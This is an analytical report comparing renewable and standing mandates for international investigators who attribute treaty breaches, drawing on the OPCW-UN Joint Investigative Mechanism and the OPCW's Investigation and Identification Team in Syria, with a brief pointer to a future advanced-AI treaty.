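# Standing and Renewable Mandates for Investigators Who Attribute Treaty Breaches

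## What attribution investigators do and what their mandates depend on

Attribution means identifying who carried out an act that a treaty prohibits, which is separate from establishing that the act took place. Laboratory tests can find the nerve agent sarin in the soil of a bombed field without revealing whose aircraft dropped the bomb. Because a government can easily dismiss an accusation from a rival, states have sometimes assigned attribution to an international team. Such a team needs a mandate, the legal authority that defines what it may examine, for whom and for how long. A renewable mandate lapses on a set date unless a political body votes to extend it, while a standing mandate has no end date.

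States have used both renewable and standing mandates to investigate chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) attributed attacks from 2015 until November 2017, when its renewable mandate lapsed after Russian vetoes. In June 2018, treaty members voted to create the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which has a standing mandate and was still reporting in 2026. Drafters of a treaty on advanced AI would have to choose between these forms or write the investigating power into the treaty itself.

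### The bodies involved

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its 193 members run it through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW has three organs under Article VIII of the CWC.

The Conference of the States Parties is the principal organ, and every member has one vote in it. Delegates should settle matters of substance by consensus. If they cannot agree, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours, after which two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The Conference adopts the budget and oversees the other organs.

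The Executive Council handles business between Conference sessions. The Conference elects the Council's 41 members for two-year terms, with a fixed number of seats for each region. A decision on substance normally needs the votes of two thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting no.

The Secretariat is the professional staff, including the inspectors. The Conference appoints its head, the Director-General, for a four-year term that can be renewed once. Staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government.

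The Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) works within the Secretariat. The Director-General set it up in April 2014 after repeated reports of toxic chemical use in the Syrian war. It determines whether anyone used chemicals as weapons there, but its mandate excludes identifying who did. According to the OPCW, the FFM has issued 21 reports covering 74 alleged instances and found use or likely use in 20 of those instances: chlorine in 14, sarin in three and mustard agent in three.

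Serbin (2025) explains in *The International Legal Framework for Management of the Chemical Weapons Prohibition* that the United Nations Security Council is separate from the OPCW and has its own legal authority. Any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a decision alone by using its veto. The OPCW's Conference and Executive Council can each refer grave cases to the Security Council. Trapp (2019), a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators and then spent 13 years at the OPCW, cautions in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that a veto may prevent any action from following.

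### From a used weapon to a broken treaty

In March 2017, aircraft attacked Ltamenah, a rebel-held town in Syria, three times in a week. Sarin bombs fell on the south of the town on the 24th and the 30th. On the 25th a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine through the roof of the hospital. Getting from these attacks to a penalty for breaking the treaty took three separate groups of people and four years.

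The FFM's task was to determine whether chemical weapons had been used at all. Its experts interview casualties, witnesses and doctors, collect samples and divide them among laboratories that work independently of each other. It reported on Ltamenah in November 2017 and June 2018, and found use or likely use. A negative finding would have left nothing to attribute, as happened after the Syrian government reported a chemical attack in the Al-Yarmouk district of Damascus in October 2017. According to the OPCW (2024), the FFM concluded in that case that there were no reasonable grounds to determine that anyone had used toxic chemicals as a weapon.

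The IIT was responsible for attributing the attacks. In its first report, which the OPCW (2020) published that April, the team concluded that Su-22 aircraft of the Syrian air force's 50th Brigade had flown from Shayrat airbase and dropped the sarin, and that an air force helicopter from Hama had dropped the chlorine. It based these conclusions on "reasonable grounds", meaning that the information was sufficient and reliable enough for an ordinarily prudent person to believe that the named party was involved. Commissions of inquiry commonly use this standard, which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The IIT judged that attacks of this kind happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but it could not establish the specific chain of command.

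The team also disclaimed any authority to make a final finding that Syria had broken the CWC. Identifying who used a chemical weapon does not always establish that a state broke the treaty. The two can seem the same when the perpetrator is a state's own air force, since every member undertakes never to use chemical weapons under any circumstances. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), a blog post, described the IIT's finding as the first formal charge by the Secretariat against a member state. But the IIT has also attributed a 2015 mustard attack in the Syrian town of Marea to the Islamic State group, which is not a party to any treaty. Whether a state broke the CWC in such a case depends on further questions, such as whether it failed to investigate and punish people who used the weapons on its territory.

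The treaty is vague about who decides that a state is in breach. According to Trapp, some negotiators insisted that each member should judge for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to decide. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Executive Council has this power, because it can decide by majority without first seeking consensus, which suits cases that need a prompt answer. France argued instead, in a statement published by the OPCW (2021), that the Conference determines compliance, because Article VIII charges the Conference with reviewing it.

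In the Ltamenah case, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days in July 2020 to declare the facilities behind the attacks, declare any remaining weapons and clear up the gaps in its original declaration. The Director-General reported in October that Syria had done none of this. On 21 April 2021 the Conference adopted the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), which suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office in the organisation. JURIST's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* (2021) reports 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions. The required two-thirds majority excludes abstentions, so the votes in favour counted as 85 per cent, although they came from only 64 per cent of the states taking part.

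Investigators supply the facts, and governments decide what to do with them. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, the Conference can suspend a member's rights after that member has failed to meet a request from the Executive Council in time.

Some of the four years fell in a gap between mandates. The FFM issued its first Ltamenah report on 2 November 2017, when the JIM had only weeks left, and the IIT did not begin work until June 2019. For about a year and a half, the OPCW had no team working to attribute a chemical attack it had already confirmed.

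### Where a mandate comes from

The Security Council created the JIM in August 2015 through resolution 2235, for a limited period that only another resolution could extend. The JIM was to identify, as far as feasible, the "individuals, entities, groups, or governments" that carried out, organised, sponsored or otherwise took part in chemical attacks (resolution 2235, quoted in Anthony 2020, *Strengthening Global Regimes*).

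The IIT's mandate comes from a decision by the treaty's members. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* describes the team as continuing the JIM's work under the sole authority of the OPCW. In paragraph 10 of its June 2018 decision, the Conference instructed the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, and the Secretariat must carry out the functions the Conference delegates to it. The instruction has no end date, but it covers only incidents in Syria where the FFM has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and on which the JIM had not already reported.

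A mandate can also be part of the treaty text. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has long contained one for investigating alleged use, in the part of its verification annex headed *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*. Inspectors have a right of access to every area that an alleged attack could have affected, and to hospitals and refugee camps. They may take the samples they consider necessary and interview eyewitnesses and medical staff. If they come across information that might identify the origin of the weapon, they must include it in their report. This last duty comes close to attribution, but the clause does not direct inspectors to look for the culprit.

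A power written into treaty text in this way is called entrenched, because only a treaty amendment can then remove it. The IIT is standing but not entrenched, since the text of the CWC does not mention it and a later Conference could end it by the same two-thirds vote that created it.

The Conference can replace one decision with another, as it did with Syria's suspension. In 2021 it decided to restore Syria's rights once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all the required measures. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell, the Conference loosened those terms. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) left the question to the Executive Council, which was to take into account "any progress made". Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* recounts that the Council restored the rights on 9 July 2026, in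 a decision that 67 states sponsored. None of this required a treaty amendment, and a Conference majority that no longer supported the IIT could end its mandate in the same way.

The FFM does not fit neatly under any of these headings. The Director-General founded it under the office's general authority to uphold the treaty's purpose. Decisions of the Executive Council and the Security Council supported it, and Syria accepted it, but member states never negotiated its terms of reference. In Trapp's assessment, this left it dependent on what the Syrian and later the Russian government would support, and open to charges of political bias. The IIT shares this weakness because it can take up only what the FFM has confirmed. The IIT's coordinator said in remarks published by the OPCW (2020) that the Ltamenah investigation relied on the FFM's reports and on material the Secretariat had collected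 inside Syria.

### When states cannot agree

Legal form matters most when governments are deadlocked, because the default rule then determines whether a mandate ends or continues. A renewable mandate ends if its opponents can prevent agreement on renewal, and in the Security Council a single permanent member can do that. Under a standing mandate, the investigators continue unless an opponent assembles a majority to stop them.

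Under the CWC, one member can request a challenge inspection of another to settle a suspicion of cheating, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to block it. Opponents therefore need 31 votes, so the inspection proceeds if 11 members decline to join them. If the Council instead had to approve each inspection under its ordinary rule, supporters would need 28 votes, and 14 members could stop the inspection by withholding theirs.

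The Executive Council went further in September 2013, when it approved the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile. It told the Secretariat to inspect any other site that a member state identified as part of the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. The Council itself could not block such an inspection. Yet Trapp records that no government used the provision, and by 2019 none had requested a challenge inspection or invoked the treaty's procedure for investigating alleged use. Trapp attributes this to states' fear of the political risks and to the fact that a botched investigation could have damaged the procedures themselves. Letting investigations proceed by default prevents opponents from blocking them, but it has no effect unless someone requests one.

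### Authority, money, staff and access

In practice, a mandate needs legal authority, money, staff, and access to places and people. An investigating body can keep its legal authority but lose its money, staff and access.

A team with a standing mandate still depends on a recurring vote for its funding. The Conference adopts the OPCW's budget at its regular sessions, and without an approved budget the team has no assured funds. The 2019 budget was the first to provide for the IIT. The Conference defeated all the amendments Iran proposed, then passed the budget by 99 votes to 27.

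Staffing problems develop more slowly. Investigators must be able to handle chemical evidence to a standard that prosecutors could later use, and Anthony warned that member states had to make sure the OPCW kept enough trained and experienced people while its resources were tight. Governments also have some say over who investigates. For inquiries under the treaty's own procedure, the Director-General keeps a list of outside experts, and a member state can reject anyone on it within 30 days.

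Access depends on whoever controls the territory. Syria had a treaty obligation to cooperate with the Secretariat, and Security Council resolution 2118 required it to give OPCW personnel immediate and unfettered access. But it kept the IIT away from Ltamenah and from witnesses and records in the country. The team relied instead on the FFM's material, its own interviews, satellite images, munition remnants and expert advice.

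The team could also have lost its funding in the 2019 budget vote. If 50 delegations had voted against the budget instead of 27, the 99 votes in favour would have fallen just short of the required two thirds, and members would have had to negotiate a new budget, perhaps one without the IIT. The June 2018 decision would have stayed in force, so the Secretariat would still have had a duty to identify the perpetrators, but with no money to hire investigators and no access to Syria.

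## The Joint Investigative Mechanism for Syria, 2015 to 2017

### One year, with a duty on Syria to cooperate

By August 2015, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) had found, with a high degree of confidence, that chlorine was being used repeatedly as a weapon in Syria. Russia and the United States jointly proposed the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), and on 7 August the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 2235*, which established it for a first term of one year.

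Paragraph 7 applied to the JIM the duty to cooperate that the Council had already imposed in resolution 2118. The government and every other party in Syria had to give full access to any place, person or material that the JIM considered relevant, provided the JIM had reasonable grounds for asking. The duty extended to rebel-held territory, where the government could not have enforced it. However, the JIM was not a court and could not compel a witness to speak or hand over a document. It also had no means of protecting witnesses who came forward.

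The JIM could investigate an attack only after the FFM had determined that someone had used, or likely used, chemicals as weapons in it. The FFM then had to turn over its whole file, including medical records and interview tapes, and the JIM could add its own evidence. If the JIM found signs of another attack, it had to refer them to the FFM. The JIM reported to the Security Council and also had to inform the OPCW's Executive Council.

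Three people led the JIM and signed its findings. In 2017 they were Edmond Mulet, a Guatemalan diplomat who had run UN peacekeeping operations, and two deputies, Judy Cheng-Hopkins and Stefan Mogl. One deputy was responsible for investigations and the other for political matters. The investigators worked in The Hague, near the OPCW, and the political and planning staff worked in New York.

### The first findings and the first renewal

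The JIM named a perpetrator in six cases. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists them in a summary of the JIM's attributions.

| Place | Date | Party the JIM held responsible | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes | 21 April 2014 | Syrian government | Chlorine |
| Qmenas | 16 March 2015 | Syrian government | Chlorine |
| Sarmin | 16 March 2015 | Syrian government | Chlorine |
| Marea | 21 August 2015 | Islamic State (ISIL) | Sulphur mustard |
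| Umm Hawsh | 15–16 September 2016 | Islamic State (ISIL) | Sulphur mustard |
| Khan Shaykhun | 4 April 2017 | Syrian government | Sarin |

The JIM announced its first four findings in the second half of 2016. It traced the government's attacks to three helicopter squadrons, according to The New Arab's *Another year to uncover Syria poison gas attack perpetrators*. That November the OPCW's Executive Council condemned Syria, the first time it had condemned a member of the CWC for using chemical weapons. Some members of the Security Council tried to act on the findings in February 2017, but Russia vetoed the attempt.

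The JIM's first term ran out while governments were still arguing over these reports. Resolution 2314, of 31 October 2016, extended it only to 18 November. Late on 17 November the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 2319* (2016), which renewed the JIM's mandate for a year. The resolution also encouraged the JIM to work with states in the region and to consult the UN's counter-terrorism bodies. Russia later complained that the JIM had done nothing about chemical terrorism.

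The JIM's mandate never legally lapsed in 2016, but many of its experienced staff left while the Security Council negotiated, and the JIM lost about six months, the figure Uruguay's delegate later gave. The harm to its cases is harder to judge. The FFM's report on Umm Hawsh, for instance, reached the Council only on 4 May 2017, and the JIM opened its investigation three weeks later, so a full staff could hardly have started much sooner. The lost months mattered more to the governments that wanted a quick renewal in 2017, which could now cite them as an example of what happens when renewal is late.

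### The vote of 24 October 2017

The JIM's second year was due to end in mid-November 2017, and it had promised its report on Khan Shaykhun and Umm Hawsh for 26 October. On 24 October, the United States asked the Council to vote on extending the same mandate for another year.

Russia first moved to adjourn until 7 November and lost, with 4 votes in favour, 8 against and 3 abstentions. It then vetoed the American draft. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* records 11 votes in favour, 2 against (Russia and Bolivia) and 2 abstentions (China and Kazakhstan).

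Council members disagreed about whether to vote on extending the JIM's mandate before or after reading its report. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the Council should read and discuss the report before deciding. He pointed out that the JIM would continue working whatever happened that day, and said that Russia would accept "clear, incontrovertible evidence" of guilt. Bolivia asked why anyone would put forward a draft knowing that it would fail, when the report was two days away.

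Britain replied that tying the mandate to the report was itself political. Members who vote before they know whom the investigators will blame cannot reward or punish the investigators for their finding. The United States and Uruguay argued that the work should continue without interruption, and Uruguay's delegate said that staff needed to know whether they would have jobs in a month. Nebenzia answered that sympathy for the staff was not the Council's business.

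Both positions had merit. A government that renews an investigation without seeing its latest work gives up a chance to correct bad methods, and three weeks remained before the deadline. But Russia's timetable would have left only ten days between the debate and the deadline, after a year in which a late renewal had already emptied the office. It would also have turned the vote on the JIM's future into a vote on its latest findings about Syria. Ethiopia took a middle position, voting for renewal but warning that nobody should read its vote as approval of a report it had not seen.

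### The evidence on Khan Shaykhun

Early on 4 April 2017, sarin killed about 100 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in Idlib province, and injured at least 200 more. The FFM's report on the attack reached the Council on 30 June, which left the JIM less than four months to decide who was responsible.

The investigators started with eight explanations, some from governments, and examined three in depth: that an aircraft dropped a sarin bomb, that someone set off a device on the ground to blame the government, and that a conventional air strike hit a store of chemicals. They set the third aside in the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) because they found nothing to connect the buildings in question with the sarin.

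The remaining possibilities were a bomb or a staged explosion, and the best physical evidence was a crater in a road in the north of the town. Satellite images showed no crater there on 3 April. The JIM gave photographs and videos of the crater to three forensic and defence institutes and two explosives experts. It was about a metre and a half wide and less than about half a metre deep. A device on the road surface would have needed roughly 10 kilograms of TNT to make it. Such a blast should have thrown fragments in every direction, but a metal cabinet a few metres away had no significant holes. A piece of thin metal casing was also buried so deep that a surface explosion was unlikely. The experts thought that a heavy object, probably filled with liquid and carrying a small explosive charge, had hit the road at high speed. They could not completely rule out another cause.

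A second line of evidence about the sarin's source was chemical. The sarin used in Khan Shaykhun was of a type made by combining isopropanol with methylphosphonyl difluoride, or DF. OPCW inspectors had kept samples of Syria's own DF when the country gave up its declared stockpile in 2014, so a laboratory could compare impurities. All five stockpile samples contained phosphorus hexafluoride, as did the samples from the town. In the laboratory's tests, this impurity formed when DF was made with hydrogen fluoride, a gas so dangerous to handle that its use suggests production in a chemical plant. Two stockpile samples also contained phosphorus oxychloride. When the laboratory made sarin from DF with that impurity, it found two more groups of by-products, both of which had also been found in Khan Shaykhun.

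The JIM concluded that the DF, an ingredient of the sarin, very likely came from Syria. It added that this finding did not establish who had released the sarin.

A third argument concerned how much sarin remained at the crater. Sarin was reportedly still present ten days later, and the Syrian government took this as a sign that a badly made ground device had failed to scatter its contents. The JIM answered that an aerial bomb holding 150 to 250 litres would leave 10 to 15 per cent of that on the ground, or 15 to about 38 litres. The device the government described held 25 litres in all. The comparison favours the bomb, but at the low estimate of 15 litres it does so only if the device scattered more than 10 of its 25 litres.

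The evidence about aircraft was the weakest part of the case. Two witnesses filmed smoke plumes over the town between 06:42 and 06:52, with the sound of an aircraft in the background, but none of the four plumes rose from the crater. Syrian logbooks recorded military aircraft in the air at the time, on missions against targets about 8 and 18 kilometres away. One pilot told the JIM he had come no closer than 7 to 9 kilometres, and a flight map from another source placed an aircraft about 5 kilometres away. A weapons expert said a bomb could reach the town from such distances, depending on speed, altitude and flight path. The JIM acknowledged that it had no specific information confirming whether a Syrian Su-22 from Shayrat airbase had carried out the attack.

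The Syrian account was also inconsistent. In April the government had stated publicly that its air force bombed Khan Shaykhun with conventional weapons around noon that day. An air force representative later told the JIM that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town.

The panel required "sufficient credible and reliable evidence" to name a perpetrator, with independent corroboration of each significant element. Ethiopia's ambassador explained to the Council that this was a lower standard than "substantial" or "overwhelming" evidence, the other levels in the JIM's methods. On this basis, the panel said it was "confident" that Syria was responsible. It identified no officer or unit, although its mandate covered individuals as well as governments.

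The Umm Hawsh finding was simpler and rested largely on ruling out other suspects. Mortar shells filled with sulphur mustard had injured two women in the village. The shells had a range of one or two kilometres and had come from the east or south-east, where ISIL was fighting the Syrian Democratic Forces, the armed group that held the village. The nearest government troops were almost nine kilometres away. Only the two groups on the front line could have fired the shells, and the panel thought it very unlikely that the Syrian Democratic Forces had shelled a village they held. As further evidence against ISIL, the panel cited the group's use of sulphur mustard at Marea the year before and the lack of any sign that the Syrian Democratic Forces had ever used it.

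### Russia's objections and the JIM's answers

The Council debated the report in public on 7 November. Mulet spoke first. Russia's delegate, Vladimir Safronkov, and Syria's, Bashar Ja'afari, attacked the investigation at length. The record of the UN Security Council's *8090th meeting* (2017) contains their objections and much of the JIM's defence.

Safronkov's main complaint was that nobody from the JIM had gone to Khan Shaykhun. He argued that no court would take seriously an investigator who had never seen the crime scene. He said that the UN's own security department and the groups that controlled the area had agreed on a visit, and that a leading figure in the Syrian opposition had offered guarantees of safety.

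Mulet conceded that a visit might have been useful. But the Nusra Front, which the Council lists as a terrorist group, held the town. The security department had warned of artillery fire and air strikes, and had advised that some risk would remain under any deal with the armed groups. People had also disturbed the crater and later filled it with concrete, so by October there was probably little left to collect. A visit could also have exposed witnesses who had helped the team. Ethiopia still found it awkward that the report left open a future visit while already stating a conclusion.

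The JIM visited Shayrat airbase in October but took no samples there. Russia considered this a basic failure, since traces of sarin would have helped to show who was to blame. The JIM explained that the base covers about ten square kilometres and that a single chemical bomb would have left little to find. That is a good reason to attach no weight to a negative result, but it is less clear why a team already on the base, with three OPCW specialists, did not take samples on the small chance that one would test positive.

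Safronkov also said that the evidence lacked a proper chain of custody, a documented record of who collected an item and who handled it afterwards. The FFM had received samples in a third country, some of them from groups opposed to the government, and he thought nobody could be certain that they came from Khan Shaykhun. By then, this objection did little to cast doubt on the use of sarin. Both the government and its opponents had handed over samples, and The Century Foundation, an American think tank, notes that these tested identically and matched the OPCW's own tests on victims. The samples from both sides also contained the same marker chemicals.

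The objection was stronger for the evidence about the weapon. Unidentified people had taken the metal fragments from the crater, and the JIM admitted that the missing chain of custody reduced the fragments' value as evidence. One fragment was a filler cap that, according to information the JIM had received, matched only Syrian chemical bombs. The tail fin, which would have helped identify the weapon, was never found. The case for a bomb therefore relied on experts' reading of photographs.

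Russia's representative, Safronkov, said that on the track supplied by the US-led coalition, the Su-22 flew parallel to the town and would have had to throw its bomb sideways, at almost 90 degrees. If his calculation was right, it ruled out an attack from that track, but not one by another aircraft or on another course. Mulet had told the Council at the start that the JIM could not be certain which type of aircraft was involved or where it had taken off. A finding against a state may not need those details, but the Council would have expected to see them.

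Safronkov suggested that someone could have copied the Syrian recipe to frame the government. Mulet held that the combination of markers would be very difficult to reproduce, even for a chemist who knew the exact composition. Ja'afari proposed instead, without offering evidence, that the United States had kept some of the DF it was supposed to destroy aboard the ship *Cape Ray* in 2014. His proposal still shows why a match with the stockpile could not by itself prove who had used the sarin.

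The hospital records were the most troubling irregularity. Of the 247 patients whose records the JIM received, 57 appeared to have entered hospital before the attack took place. Another 42 seemed to have arrived at 07:00 at a hospital 30 kilometres away. The JIM thought the cause might be poor record-keeping in the chaos, or possibly some form of staging, but wrote that it had not investigated the discrepancies. That is hard to reconcile with what Mulet told the Council, which was that the team had scrutinised the irregularities and that they did not change its assessment. The records do not outweigh the evidence from the crater and the chemical analysis, but a longer investigation could have checked them.

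Safronkov asked Mulet several more questions, including whether anyone had tested the steel fragments or looked for traces of the explosive. Mulet did not speak again before the meeting closed, so the public record of that day contains no reply.

Some members without an obvious stake in protecting Syria also had doubts. Kazakhstan found the conclusions about the Syrian air force "not thoroughly convincing", and Ethiopia called the report a work in progress. Both still wanted the mandate extended so that the work could continue, and neither shared Russia's view that the JIM could not go on without comprehensive changes.

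### The votes of November 2017

China Daily's *Security Council fails to adopt US-drafted resolution on chemical attacks probe* (2017) reports that Russia and the United States had circulated competing drafts on 2 November. The drafts were closer than the speeches suggest. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, told the Council on 7 November that the United States could accept Russia's wording on chemical terrorism, access to sites and high standards of evidence, but not language that she said would keep Syria from being investigated or found responsible.

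The Council considered both drafts on 16 November. Russia had submitted its draft first, so the Council's rules called for voting on it first, but Russia asked for the American draft to go ahead of it. The request failed with 3 votes for, 7 against and 5 abstentions, according to the UN Security Council's record of the meeting, and Russia withdrew its draft.

Russia then vetoed the American draft, which received 11 votes in favor. Bolivia also voted against it, and China and Egypt abstained. Kazakhstan, which had abstained in October, voted for it. The draft would have had the Council take note of the JIM's latest findings, which Russia rejected.

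Bolivia then used another rule to reintroduce the Russian text as its own. The Daily Herald's *Rival US and Russian resolutions defeated on Syria weapons* describes this as part of a three-hour drama. This draft would also have extended the JIM for one year. It called on the Secretary-General to seek recommendations, and Russia presented the changes as a way to bring the JIM up to the standards of the CWC, with on-site evidence and better sampling. Britain had dismissed Russia's proposal on 7 November as a "cynical ploy" to discredit the investigators. The objection to the proposal was that it combined improvements to how the team collected evidence with a separate matter, the reopening of its existing findings.

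Bolivia's draft received 4 votes, with 7 against and 4 abstentions, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*. It fell five votes short of the nine that any resolution requires, so no veto was needed to block it.

The next day, Japan proposed extending the JIM for only 30 days, with the possibility of a further extension. Its draft had been trimmed to points on which members professed to agree. Twelve members voted for it, one more than had supported the American text. Bolivia again joined Russia in voting against, and China abstained, as UN News reported in *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel investigating chemical weapons* (2017). Russia's veto was its third against renewal in less than four weeks.

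Security Council Report (2017), an organisation that follows the Council's work, describes two last proposals that members discussed that evening. Italy drafted a letter asking the Secretary-General to keep the JIM's offices and administrative arrangements in place until 31 December while the Council decided what to do. Sweden and Uruguay circulated a compromise that would extend the mandate for a full year. Russia opposed both, and the mandate expired at midnight.

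### What the JIM left undone

Sanders-Zakre warned at the time in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* that the interruption could substantially delay new investigations even if the Council later found a compromise. Several delegations spoke of about 60 cases still waiting, but these were allegations that the FFM would first have had to confirm.

One case, the sarin attack of 30 March at Ltamenah, was ready for the JIM to investigate. The OPCW (2017) had published the FFM's report on it two weeks before the JIM's mandate ended. Sweden told the Council that it looked forward to the investigation, but the case had to wait for the IIT.

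Work on older cases was also unfinished. The panel had said it might reopen its four cases from 2016 if new information came in. Nobody had yet established who in the Syrian government ordered the attack on Khan Shaykhun, or who carried it out. An initial screening had found some of the same marker chemicals in samples from earlier sarin attacks in Syria, and the JIM considered this worth further study because it could have linked those attacks to the same government stockpile.

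## The case for mandates that expire unless renewed

An end date lets governments create an investigative body before they know whom it will accuse, how well it will work or how long they will need it. They can decide on its future once they have seen its work. The JIM's end date can still look like a mistake, because no one had yet attributed a confirmed sarin attack when the JIM closed.

### Who controls an accuser

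A finding that a government used chemical weapons can lead to sanctions or the loss of voting rights, and other governments may cite it to justify military action. States therefore want some control over whoever makes such findings, and a renewal vote gives them that control at regular intervals. A government that has lost confidence in the investigators can vote against extending their mandate without having to prove misconduct.

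Russia has the strictest view of who should hold this control. In *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018), issued just after the Conference voted to create the IIT, the Russian Foreign Ministry argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states and that attribution is a major element of that power. The ministry said the OPCW could take on attribution only through a treaty amendment. Russia still held this position in October 2025, when its envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the OPCW's Executive Council that any attribution work goes beyond the Convention (TASS, *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons*, 2025).

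India's ambassador, Rajamony (2018), told the Conference in *Explanation of Vote* that India wanted to strengthen the Convention. India's main objection, quoted in the Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons* (2020), was that the decision would give the Director-General, "as an individual, unprecedented and unchecked powers" and open the office to partisan use. In a later statement, the Indian Embassy in the Netherlands complained that a "divisive vote" had shifted power from the member states' two organs to the Secretariat.

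Ecuador condemned the chemical attacks in Syria in the strongest terms. In a statement published by the OPCW, it asked for decisions by consensus, which it thought would help protect the organisation's credibility. In *Explanation of Vote*, Syria's ambassador, Al-Sabbagh (2018), gave eight reasons for voting no. He objected, among other things, that a technical organisation would now conduct "penal and legal investigations", and predicted that nobody could implement the decision.

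These objections concern which body holds the power and how states grant it more than how long it lasts. A one-year mandate from the Conference would not satisfy Russia, which denies that the Conference can order attribution at all. It would only partly meet India's concern, because the Director-General would have the same powers between votes. Ecuador's proposal would go further than a Security Council mandate, because if every renewal needed consensus, any of the OPCW's 193 members could block it, including the one under investigation.

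Security Council control over renewal also gives power to few states. Fifteen states vote, and only five of them can block a renewal alone. India and Ecuador always have a vote in the Conference, but they sit on the Security Council only when elected. The Conference can also restrain an investigator whose mandate has no end date, since it appoints the Director-General for a fixed term, adopts the budget and can revoke the mandate. But all of these controls require a majority, so a state that expects to be outvoted has little reason to rely on them.

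Russia's claim that attribution is part of coercion is harder to accept. The IIT has no authority to find a state in breach of the treaty. Naming a perpetrator may prompt governments to impose penalties, but they still have to decide to do so.

### Correcting or closing a poor investigator

The JIM's last report had gaps, such as irregular hospital records that it never explained. A body that needs its mandate renewed each year has a reason to address such problems, and if it does not, states can let the mandate expire.

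Evidence from the wider United Nations suggests that bodies without an end date can escape this kind of scrutiny. In March 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres launched UN80, a reform programme that included a review of how states create and end UN mandates. That August, he reported in the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative* (2025) that the Secretariat's budget documents cited nearly 4,000 resolutions and other texts as authority for its work. More than 85 per cent of these texts had no instructions on review or termination. About 50 citations referred to mandates that appeared inactive, such as the Millennium Development Goals, whose target date was 2015. Guterres proposed that states include expiry clauses in new resolutions.

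In the negotiations described in the UN General Assembly's *Interim Report back by the Co-Chairs* (2025), several delegations held that a mandate should remain valid until states complete or terminate it, while others wanted expiry clauses from the outset. Experts who briefed the group had offered the Security Council's time-limited mandates as an example of structured review.

States reached the compromise on 31 March 2026 in the UN General Assembly resolution *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026). They agreed to put a review clause in every new or renewed mandate and encouraged reviews every three to five years. They promised sunset clauses, which the resolution calls retirement clauses, only "as appropriate". Under the default rule, which did not change, a mandate stays valid until states have fully implemented it or it expires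 under its own terms, unless they decide otherwise. *UN80*, an account by the International Service for Human Rights, records 168 votes in favour and 4 against. Russia, the main opponent of the text, had called for the vote.

The resolution also shields some existing mandates from the coming reviews unless states agree otherwise, including those on ongoing political situations that affect international peace and security. An inquiry into attacks in a continuing war would fit that description. Human rights organisations had asked for similar caution in a joint submission coordinated by ISHR (2026), which urged states to protect human rights mandates from "arbitrary or standardised sunset provisions". Under many of those mandates, as under the JIM's, investigators report on governments that would prefer the investigations to stop.

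States were still arguing about the details months later. The United Nations' *Ad hoc Working Group on Mandate Implementation Review* transcribes a debate on 2 June in which the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, upheld the rule that mandates stay valid until states have implemented them or they expire. The European Union said that states create mandates to achieve agreed objectives, "not to exist indefinitely". In September, the working group's co-chairs told the General Assembly that the model clauses they had issued in May were reference tools that states could adapt (Brattested and Wallace, 2026, *GA*). Members had not yet discussed the co-chairs' proposed criteria for renewing or retiring existing mandates.

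UN80 therefore supports regular review much more clearly than automatic expiry, and states can adopt the first without the second. In the *EU Statement -- UN General Assembly* (2026), the European Union's members asked that the standard review clause require states to determine whether a mandate should continue. Such a clause forces governments to look at an investigator's record on a fixed date, but the work continues if they cannot agree on what to do.

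A recurring vote does not guarantee careful review. Guterres found that mandates tended to be renewed by default even where the review instructions were clear. Since 2010, more than half of the General Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects had been worded very similarly to earlier versions.

The renewal of the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) attracted intense attention, but the vote was a poor way to improve its work. Only a working team could have resolved the doubts that Ethiopia and Kazakhstan had raised about Khan Shaykhun. Once the mandate lapsed, the JIM could no longer go back to the hospital records. Neither could the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), because its mandate excludes incidents the JIM had already reported on.

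### Agreeing despite an uncertain future

Temporary arrangements are common in international law. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, on economics, the environment, human rights and security. More than half had an end date, according to *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019). *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020) reports that just over half of environmental agreements have a finite term, compared with more than 80 per cent of economic ones.

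In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) considers a government that expects to gain from an agreement but knows that events could turn the gain into a loss. If the agreement has no end date, the government might be stuck with bad terms for decades, so it may refuse to sign. With a five-year term, it risks at most five bad years and can then bargain again. Koremenos tested predictions from this reasoning on a random sample of agreements. States used finite terms more often when the future was more uncertain and when they were more averse to risk, and less often when such terms were more burdensome.

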